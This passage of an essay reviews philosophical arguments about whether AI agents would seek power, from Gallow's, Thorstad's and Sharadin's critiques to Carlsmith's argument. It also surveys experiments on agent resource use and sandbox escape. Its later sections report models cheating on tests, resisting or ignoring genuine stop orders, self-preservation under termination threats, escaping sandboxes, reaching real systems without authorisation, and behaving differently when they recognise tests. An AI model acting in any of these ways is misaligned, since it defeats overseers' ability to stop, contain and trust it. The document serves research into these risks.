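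An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both the easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please agent would want that power, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power, and where seeking more is risky and may rule out a quiet private life. The theorems are therefore most informative about a future system that could take over, and much less informative about one with rivals of similar strength.

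An agent can have power in this sense without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each could have any topping by suggesting it. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. One person's power comes at another's expense only when they want different things and will not give way.

### Gallow's even odds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also assumes random goals but reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what we should expect her to do if we know nothing about her desires. In his model, how much she values one possible history of the world gives no information about how much she values another. The values all have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above it as below it.

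A history includes Sia's own actions, so the model allows her to have preferences about them. If she most wants to calculate the digits of π, she may also dislike interrupting her calculations to gather resources.

Gallow counts an action as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random from her options. Even by this low standard, he finds no general tendency towards cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources. When Sia has two options, she is always equally likely to choose either, because any desires that favour the first have equally likely mirror-image desires that favour the second. In the mirror image, whatever she valued above average is valued below average by the same amount.

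This is compatible with Tarsney's result that random agents always take the all-purpose resource, because the two kinds of agents can care about different things. Tarsney's agents value only final outcomes, and they can reach the same outcomes with or without the resource. Sia may also care about how she got there, so "cured the disease after seizing a laboratory" and "cured the disease without seizing one" are separate outcomes with unrelated values. The outcomes she can reach with the resource therefore don't include those she can reach without it. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, and that this would rule out absolute convergence. But he thinks an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals should consider it just as likely to like seeking power, so agents might still choose power more often than not.

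Gallow rejects the reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at very little cost. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the superintelligence's costs are low is assuming something about its desires. He also finds it uninformative to define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. Such power is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles that cost nothing, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary, but defends them because they show that agents will accept some cost or risk to gain power, which doesn't follow from power being useful when it is free.

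### The biases Gallow does find

With more than two options, or a series of choices, the odds are no longer always even. Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, if her desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose that one option leads to a single history for certain, and two others each lead to one of two histories, decided by a coin toss. The value of a coin-toss option is the average of two histories' values, which tends to be closer to the middle than the value of a single history. The certain option is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. Sia chooses it about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent of the time. This bias gives little support to the usual list of convergent goals. Gallow points out that the results of cognitive enhancement are hard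 to foresee, so the bias might even make Sia less likely to choose it.

She is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose that changing them would make her choose prize *a*, while keeping them would leave her free to choose *a* or *b*. Even if she cares about the change itself, only one of the three possible histories involves changing her desires. If each is equally likely to be the one she values most, she has a two-thirds chance of keeping them. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

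The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best of the ten, so the chance that she waits is nine in ten. The reasoning is the same as with the two doors, and the result agrees with the work of Turner and colleagues.

But having more choices doesn't necessarily make an agent safer or more powerful. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so she will probably play. He also warns that an action can be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000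 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

One of his less comforting results is that if Sia has three options, she chooses each with a probability of at least 25 per cent. This minimum halves with each added option, so it is close to zero when there are many. But if one of only three options were a disaster for people, a 25 per cent chance of it would be a good reason not to build Sia. Tarsney similarly says that a 50 per cent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

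### Models without tools

A reader who commented on an online draft of Gallow's paper objected that none of its models contains an action like improving technology, which makes later actions more effective. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, nearly all the best plans might start by improving technology. The reader suggested a world of 1,000 numbers, which the agent can edit slightly at each of a million steps. The agent can also start by developing technology that makes its later edits larger. Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen, because more plans begin with such an action but those plans may leave more to chance. The reader then proposed removing all uncertainty and keeping the number of options the same, so that neither bias would apply.

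A much smaller model shows what the dispute depends on. A dial starts at 0, and an agent has ten turns. Each turn, it must move the dial one place left or right, but it may use its first turn to build a lever instead, after which every turn moves the dial ten places. Each of the three possible first moves can be followed by 512 different sequences of moves. If every full sequence has its own unrelated random value, as Gallow assumes, the agent builds the lever one time in three, as often as if it chose its first move at random.

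Now suppose the agent wants the dial as close as possible to some target, and every target between −100 and 100 is equally likely. Without the lever, the agent can't move the dial beyond 10 in either direction, but with the lever it can get within 10 places of any target. The lever is better for 80 per cent of targets, worse for 9 per cent, and makes no difference for the rest.

The change is that similar outcomes now have similar values. Someone who wants a disease cured, for example, will usually be almost as happy with a cure that arrives a day later. If the values are unrelated, an agent whose favourite position is 51 has no more reason to like 50 than 3. A tool helps an agent by getting it closer to what it wants, and Sia's desires are so disorderly that "closer" means nothing to her. Other readers of the draft criticised the independence assumption on these grounds, and it is the main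 weakness of Gallow's argument.

Without the independence assumption, the answer depends on which similarities matter and which targets are common, so dropping the assumption doesn't prove the other side right. If most agents wanted the dial somewhere between −9 and 9, most would be better off without the lever, but an observer would have to know something about the agents' goals to tell whether this was the case.

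### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the counting method to argue against Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options include a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so entering is now the better choice for most goals. With one shutdown state and three other outcomes, three agents in four avoid shutdown. If ten dream states replace the shutdown state, ten in 13 enter Dreamland.

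Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad choices. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then telling AI systems about Dreamland would easily solve the problem. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same as being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but points out that it gives up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

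It seems right to count the ten dream states as one outcome, because an agent that wants paperclips has no reason to prefer one dream to another. If all ten have the same value, they offer the agent no more than a single state would, and three in four agents again avoid shutdown. But deciding which outcomes count as different requires knowing something about the agents' goals. Dividing the other three outcomes finely enough could make avoiding shutdown look almost certain, while lumping them together could reduce its apparent probability to one half.

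### Relabelled goals and trained agents

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by reassigning its goals. He imagines having the chance to help an old lady across the street, and says that he values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These values can be assigned to the four actions in 24 ways, and a crime is the best choice in 18 of them, the same three-quarters majority as for door B. His harmlessness is not a matter of luck, though, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the majority without making him more dangerous.

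He argues that the same holds for a system that can learn values and was trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, since it needs only an imperfect grasp of morality to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This is a fair criticism of inferring probabilities from the count, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it when they warned that some goals are more likely than others. It is less convincing as reassurance, because a system can know what is right without wanting to do it, and training that rewards success at a task could favour some particular unwanted goal far more often than chance would. One reader of Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to ask how often real training produces them. On that view, we would need evidence about training to tell whether the risk is greater or smaller than the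 count suggests.

### Results that do not depend on counting

Dreamland and the old lady are problems for arguments that count goals, but not for results in which one position gives an agent everything it had before and something more. If extra money raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent whichever outcome the agent aims for, the money helps however finely one divides the outcomes and however likely the different goals are. An agent with trained goals has the same reason to take the money as an agent with random ones, unless it objects to how it would get the money. Similarly, an agent that can still enter Dreamland tomorrow loses nothing by staying awake today, provided the delay doesn't set back its goals.

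This supports a modest version of the claim that almost any agent would want resources: other things being equal, an agent has reason to take a resource that would help with whatever it might aim for. Other things are often not equal, but the theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares allows for some expenditure, since it requires only that the agent gain at least as much in resources as it uses to take them.

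No theorem of this kind supports the fourth premise, that greater ability gives an agent reason to acquire more resources. Testing it would require comparing a more able agent with a less able one that has the same goal, as in the examples of the sand counter and the lost ring. But the agents in these models already make the best possible choice, so they cannot get better at choosing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent an increase in intelligence only crudely, for example with an agent that can act only once every hundred turns until it acquires more computing power. For the same reason, the theorems give little direct support to the claim that agents want more intelligence, except where intelligence can be treated as another resource or as a source of information.

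An observer who knows the agent's goal does not need a theorem about most goals. If a company trains a system to earn as much as possible from a portfolio of shares, anyone can see that more capital would help it. Developers always know more than the observer in these proofs, because they choose the training tasks, but they can still be wrong about which goals the training produced.

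## Whether agents act on the reasons they have to acquire resources

An agent can have a reason to acquire resources and not act on it. The fifth premise is that capable AI systems will act on such reasons to a degree that harms people. Philosophers have argued for and against this prediction, and researchers have begun to test it by giving AI agents ordinary tasks and observing what they do when extra access or resources are available.

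### From what helps a goal to what an agent does

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things, such as power, would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad calls the first claim goal realization and the second goal pursuit. He thinks goal pursuit needs its own argument, because agents usually have several goals and are not always willing to advance one at the expense of the rest.

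Thorstad wants money but would not rob a bank for it, because he values other things too. He admits that he might occasionally compromise his scruples, but says he would not abandon them even for a great gain. To predict what he will do, we have to know what he would give up as well as what the money would buy.

Thorstad's third claim, catastrophic goal pursuit, is that many agents will pursue their goals far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people sometimes pursue money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He says people don't try to rule the world partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them find the idea unappealing.

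He is right that goal realization does not establish the other two claims. The power-seeking theorems don't establish them either, because they can't show how often training will produce a system with scruples. But his evidence about people is weaker than it looks. Hardly anyone has ever had a realistic chance of ruling the world, so we know little about how many would take it.

### Acquiring more rather than less

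Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks whether agents have the reason Bostrom attributes to them. Almost everyone in this debate accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. On this view, Bostrom's conclusion requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and whether it does depends on what "promotes" means.

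On the obvious definition, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this leaves open what to compare the action with. Suppose we compare it with doing nothing, and a job applicant will get the job only if she does nothing more, because any follow-up message would ruin her chances. Doing nothing is the way to get the job, but by this definition it doesn't promote her goal, because it can't be more likely to succeed than itself.

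Suppose instead that we compare the action with the chance of success just before it. A lecturer who wants tenure will probably decide to publish regularly (probability 0.88), which would give her a 0.95 chance of tenure. She might publish sporadically (0.10), which would give her a 0.75 chance, or never publish (0.02), which would give her a 0.001 chance. Before she decides, her overall chance is

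0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

By this standard, publishing sporadically would work against her goal, because it lowers her chance of success from 0.911 to 0.75. That seems wrong, since publishing sporadically is far better than never publishing.

Sharadin's solution is to compare each action with a specific alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons then depend on the alternative too. For example, a man called Brett has a reason to eat people rather than eat poison, almost whatever he wants. Other people need to fear Brett only if those are likely to be his only options.

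Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none at all. Sharadin considers this harmless, because agents will rarely face only those two options. People could even rule out that choice by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. Someone who wants to be middle class would do better with a moderate amount.

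Sharadin is right to ask for a comparison, like the one Arbital makes between plane tickets at different prices. The gum example proves less, because buying gum is a capped goal and the buyer can easily tell when it's done. An agent with an open-ended goal can nearly always do more with extreme amounts of resources than with moderate ones. Even an agent with a capped goal might prefer extreme amounts if, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it could always make success slightly more certain without giving anything up.

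Sharadin answers a similar objection by arguing that nobody has shown that most goals require extreme amounts of resources, and that Bostrom can't assume they do, because his argument is supposed to work for agents whose goals are unknown. Sharadin also thinks that any reasons to acquire resources are likely to be very weak. If so, an agent with stronger reasons for restraint would hold back, so whether AI systems acquire resources depends largely on whether they will have such reasons for restraint.

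### Scruples that are missing or too weak

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed one of the leading arguments that some AI systems will seek power over people. In Thorstad's presentation, Carlsmith makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building systems with the right goals will be much harder than building systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
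4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The third claim suggests a reply to the bank example. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about the law and other people. Developers mostly judge an AI system by its behavior, and a system might behave well enough to be worth selling without caring about the law or other people. Thorstad accepts that such a defect could be hard to detect. Advanced systems are difficult to interpret, and one that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to hide that.

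Carlsmith's fourth claim is also weaker than catastrophic goal pursuit, because it is about some systems rather than a wide range of agents. If one of 20 widely used systems lacked scruples, Thorstad could be right about the other 19 and people might still be in danger. But defending Carlsmith's fifth claim would then require explaining how that one system could defeat both people and the other 19.

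Thorstad's main objection is that goals can be wrong to different degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has a wrong goal, but not a worrying one. A catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about disempowering people, or one that cares so much about something else that it would accept their disempowerment to get more of it.

A system of the second type could have real scruples and behave well until it became more able. Suppose an agent values each machine part it makes at 1 and counts stealing a factory as a loss of 500. It can make 100 parts honestly or 300 with a stolen factory. Stealing would gain it only 200 parts, which is less than the loss of 500, so it doesn't steal. If it later learns to make 3,000 parts with a stolen factory, while honest work still yields 100, stealing would gain it 2,900. It now steals, although it dislikes stealing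 as much as before. If its goal were capped at 400 parts, stealing could never gain it more than 300, so it wouldn't steal however able it became. It also wouldn't steal if its refusal to do so were absolute.

Developers have trained systems with faulty goals. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves, as Simmel's miser values money. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none involves anything close to a goal that would lead a system to disempower humanity. He expects broader training to make these errors rarer. When he suggested the key-collecting strategy to GPT-4o, it replied that hoarding keys would be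 counterproductive.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strong drives aimed at the wrong things. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of their online supplement, argues that companies will train AI systems on harder and harder problems, which take persistence and initiative to solve. A simple drug might cure Alzheimer's disease, but curing ageing would probably require a system that designs its own experiments and keeps going when they fail. Persistence is useful even when aimed slightly off target. For example, evolution gave people separate desires, such as one for hot meals, instead of a single desire for descendants. These desires served reproduction well until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

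In their discussion of instrumental convergence, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. They argue that a superintelligence with thousands of strange preferences would want resources for most of them, just as drivers with different destinations nearly all stop for fuel. They accept that an AI could care deeply about people, but doubt that companies racing to build superintelligence will produce one that does.

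The comparison with evolution supports Thorstad too, because evolution also gave people sympathy and a sense of fairness, and most persistent people do not rob banks. Developers can also test and retrain a system with foresight, which evolution lacked. But Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reason to expect persistence, since customers will pay for it. A persistent agent that meets an obstacle is more likely to consider a forbidden way around it.

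### Resources that an agent needs for its task

In an experiment on resource use, an agent that rents a second server because its job requires one is doing what its user wants. If it finishes the same job by using someone else's server without permission, it breaks a rule, but it may have no aim beyond the job. If it keeps the server afterwards to use for other goals, or gathers servers the job never required, it is acquiring resources in the way that worries people like Bostrom.

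In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied resources that agents were permitted to use. They collected 194 failed attempts to write short functions and 126 failed repairs to larger software projects. A model shown a failed attempt could receive extra computation in the form of a written planning step, information about what the program should do, or feedback from running tests. They tried every combination on the same failures to measure how much each resource improved the next attempt.

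On the short functions, information raised the programs' pass rate on hidden tests by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, and feedback raised it by at most about 3 points. The benefit of extra computation fell from 13 points for the weakest of six models to about 1 point for the two strongest. This fits the idea that ability can replace resources, but the test covered only one planning step before a single revision, so it is little evidence about whether a capable agent would have a use for a data centre.

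Lyu and colleagues then let four models choose one resource. Three, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked for feedback in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. On the short functions, these three did worse than they would have by choosing a resource at random. The fourth, GPT-5.6, asked for information about half the time on the short functions but mostly asked for feedback on the larger projects.

So an agent can have a good reason to want one resource and regularly ask for another. The models' preference may be less foolish than it seems, because the information available to them was unusually good. For the larger projects, another model had written that information from the correct solution, which a programmer would not normally have. Code retrieved from the project barely helped when the researchers gave the models that instead. Running the tests is a sensible habit in ordinary work, and these models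 may have kept to it when something better was available. The experiment offers no evidence that they wanted resources for anything except the task.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much an agent's actions affect what happens later. They define empowerment as

empowerment = average of *I*(action; later state | present state)

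*I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the later state. Suppose an agent uses four doors equally often. If they lead to four different rooms, its choice of door gives 2 bits of information about where it will end up. If they all lead to the same room, it gives none. An agent that always uses the same door also scores zero, even if it could open the others. Empowerment in this sense therefore depends on what the agent actually does, while power in the theorems measures how much it could achieve from its position.

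Empowerment can be calculated without knowing an agent's goal, but it often correlates with success. In three of four settings on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, rank correlations between empowerment and reward were between 0.83 and 0.94, although Song and colleagues compared only four models. The fourth setting, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. On a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, larger models had more empowerment and more success. On similar tasks for a retailer, the pattern reversed. All the models failed at least 93 per cent of the retail tasks, and the smaller ones made so many different invalid requests that the varied error messages looked like influence.

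In another of their tests, an agent had to log in to a website to do its task. Estimated empowerment rose sharply when it entered a valid password and stayed low when it entered a wrong one. Song and colleagues suggest that such jumps could help people notice when an agent gains unusual access. But this login was part of the agent's task, so a jump shows only that an agent has gained control, and someone still has to check whether it was allowed to.

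### Seven models as system administrators

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them maintenance, repair and security jobs. Each run was one long conversation with ten tasks and up to 25 steps per task. The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete without gaining extra power, but where extra power might still look useful. They counted a model as seeking power if it tried to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required.

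Each of the seven models completed ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven, also judged the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82 per cent.

| Condition | Tasks flagged, before correction |
|---|---|
| No added pressure | 2.00% |
| Threat to terminate the model if it passed too few tests | 1.00% |
| Notice that people would review its work for shortcuts | 2.14% |
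| Both the threat and the notice | 2.14% |

Each condition had 700 tasks, so these percentages correspond to 14, 7, 15 and 15 flagged tasks. The threat did not make power-seeking more common on average. The apparent drop in power-seeking in the second row could easily be chance, since it disappears when the notice is added.

The researchers then checked the judge's work and agreed with 40 of its 51 flags, about 1.4 per cent of all tasks. They published corrected rates for each model but not for each condition. The table also gives scores for two other kinds of misbehavior, cheating on the tests that checked the work and resisting a change of goal, but neither counts towards power-seeking.

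| Model | Power-seeking, before correction | Power-seeking, corrected | Cheating on tests | Resisting a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.03% | 2.2% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.78% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 5.56% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.8% | 0.28% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 1.54% | 8.4% | 34.0% |
| Grok 4 | 1.3% | 0.78% | 1.8% | 29.5% |
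| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Azarm and colleagues tested whether the judge would notice power-seeking by explicitly instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in 40 further runs. The judge flagged all 40. These are whole runs, whereas the 1.82 per cent is a share of single tasks. The 51 flagged tasks could have affected at most 18 per cent of the 280 runs in the ordinary experiment. The instructed runs show that the judge can recognise blatant power-seeking, but they are weaker evidence that it can recognise subtle cases. The researchers read only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, found no mistakes, and assumed that there were none in the rest.

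Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate may reflect confusion more than ambition. It could see the names of later tasks, and it often started on them without instructions, guessing what they required. Very little of the flagged behaviour involved gathering resources. Azarm and colleagues scored that category separately and found an average of 0.87 per cent, compared with 2.38 per cent for unauthorised changes to the computer's set-up. These category scores are hard to compare with the overall rate. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 3.7 per cent for acquiring resources but only 0.8 per cent for power-seeking overall.

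Power-seeking was more common when a task took more steps. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, but only 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. The difference remained when Azarm and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, so it can't be explained only by some tasks being both hard and tempting. This fits the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, which suggests that persistence leads agents to break rules. But only two of the seven models showed a significant link on their own, and one of them was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose confusion may also have grown as it struggled. Grok 4 Fast, which had no flags, tended to give up after four or five steps.

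The resistance scores look more worrying than the power-seeking rates. In some runs, the models received a genuine security alert, with the correct code, telling them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected most of these alerts because it took them for tricks, and GPT-5.2 asked for better proof that they were real. Ignoring a real order to stop is dangerous whatever the motive. But suspecting that a message is forged is different from wanting to keep running, and developers could probably reduce that suspicion by giving models a reliable way to recognise who is speaking.

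Opus 4.6 did show something closer to self-preservation. When threatened with termination, it often went back to tasks it had failed so that it would pass enough tests to avoid being shut down. It said openly that it was doing this, and it always finished its current task first. This is the kind of instrumental reasoning Omohundro predicted, but the model responded to the threat by doing more of the work people had given it.

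The experiment is good evidence that these seven models rarely grabbed power during short, ordinary technical jobs. It can't show what they would do over weeks of work, which Azarm and colleagues suggest testing next. Several of the models are also no longer among the most capable.

### Whether more capable models take more

If scruples can fail when the gain is large enough, more capable models might break more rules. Anthropic has tested several generations of Claude for this with an evaluation called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the evaluation gives a model a routine task inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the model can reach. Something outside the sandbox would help the model finish the task, so it has a reason to take that resource but no permission to do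 so.

Anthropic's most serious measure counts cases in which a model used something from outside the sandbox without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5 misused credentials or files in this way in 25.8 per cent of tests, and the latest models, including Mythos 5.2, did so in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent (Loupia, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, 2026). Mythos 5.1, an intermediate version, did so in 12.7 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

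The newer models still accessed something outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but they were much less likely than Mythos 5 to then misuse it.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding security flaws in software, so a loss of ability does not explain the decline. This is evidence against the idea that greater ability always makes a system take more. It does not show that ability by itself improves behavior, because Anthropic also changed the training. 杨 reports that the company has not fully established why the newer models do better, but thinks that training them to respect boundaries may have helped.

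Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68 to 96 per cent when researchers described the sandbox and its rules, and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission. The credentials and files were as useful for the task as before, so their usefulness can't explain the change. This supports Thorstad's view that we can't predict what an agent will do from what would help it. The models may have come to care about the rules, or they may have inferred that someone was watching. We can't tell which from the rates alone.

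A lower rate also does not guarantee less harm. The fall from 25.8 to 1.6 per cent is about 16-fold, so newer models given 16 times as many opportunities would commit about the same number of violations. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding ways out of a sandbox and can do more serious things once outside.

Another difficulty is that AI systems are becoming harder to check. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Models also increasingly recognise tests. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings and found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts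 for Mythos 5.2 and in 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models.

Awareness of being tested could have had a small or large effect on the Siren results. Suppose that a model with an overall misuse rate of 1.6 per cent never misused outside resources when the thought of a test influenced it. If that thought influenced it in 43 per cent of scenarios, its misuse rate in the rest would be about 2.8 per cent. At 95 per cent, the rate in the rest would be 32 per cent. The 43 per cent comes from Anthropic's audits and the 95 per cent is invented, so neither measures how often this happened in Siren. A model that notices a test may also behave as it would have anyway. As cheema complains, Anthropic has published little or nothing about how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

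A model that knows it is being tested could also behave worse, because it might think its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. These figures don't give a meaningful rate of misbehaviour, because in most of those transcripts the model may have had no opportunity to reach a real system.

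Rates can be much higher when a model has the opportunity. In one exercise, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 also did worst in Siren, which is some evidence that Siren measures something real. All these incidents began with an exercise that people had assigned, so they are better evidence that a model may go too far in pursuing a task than that it gathers resources for goals of its own.
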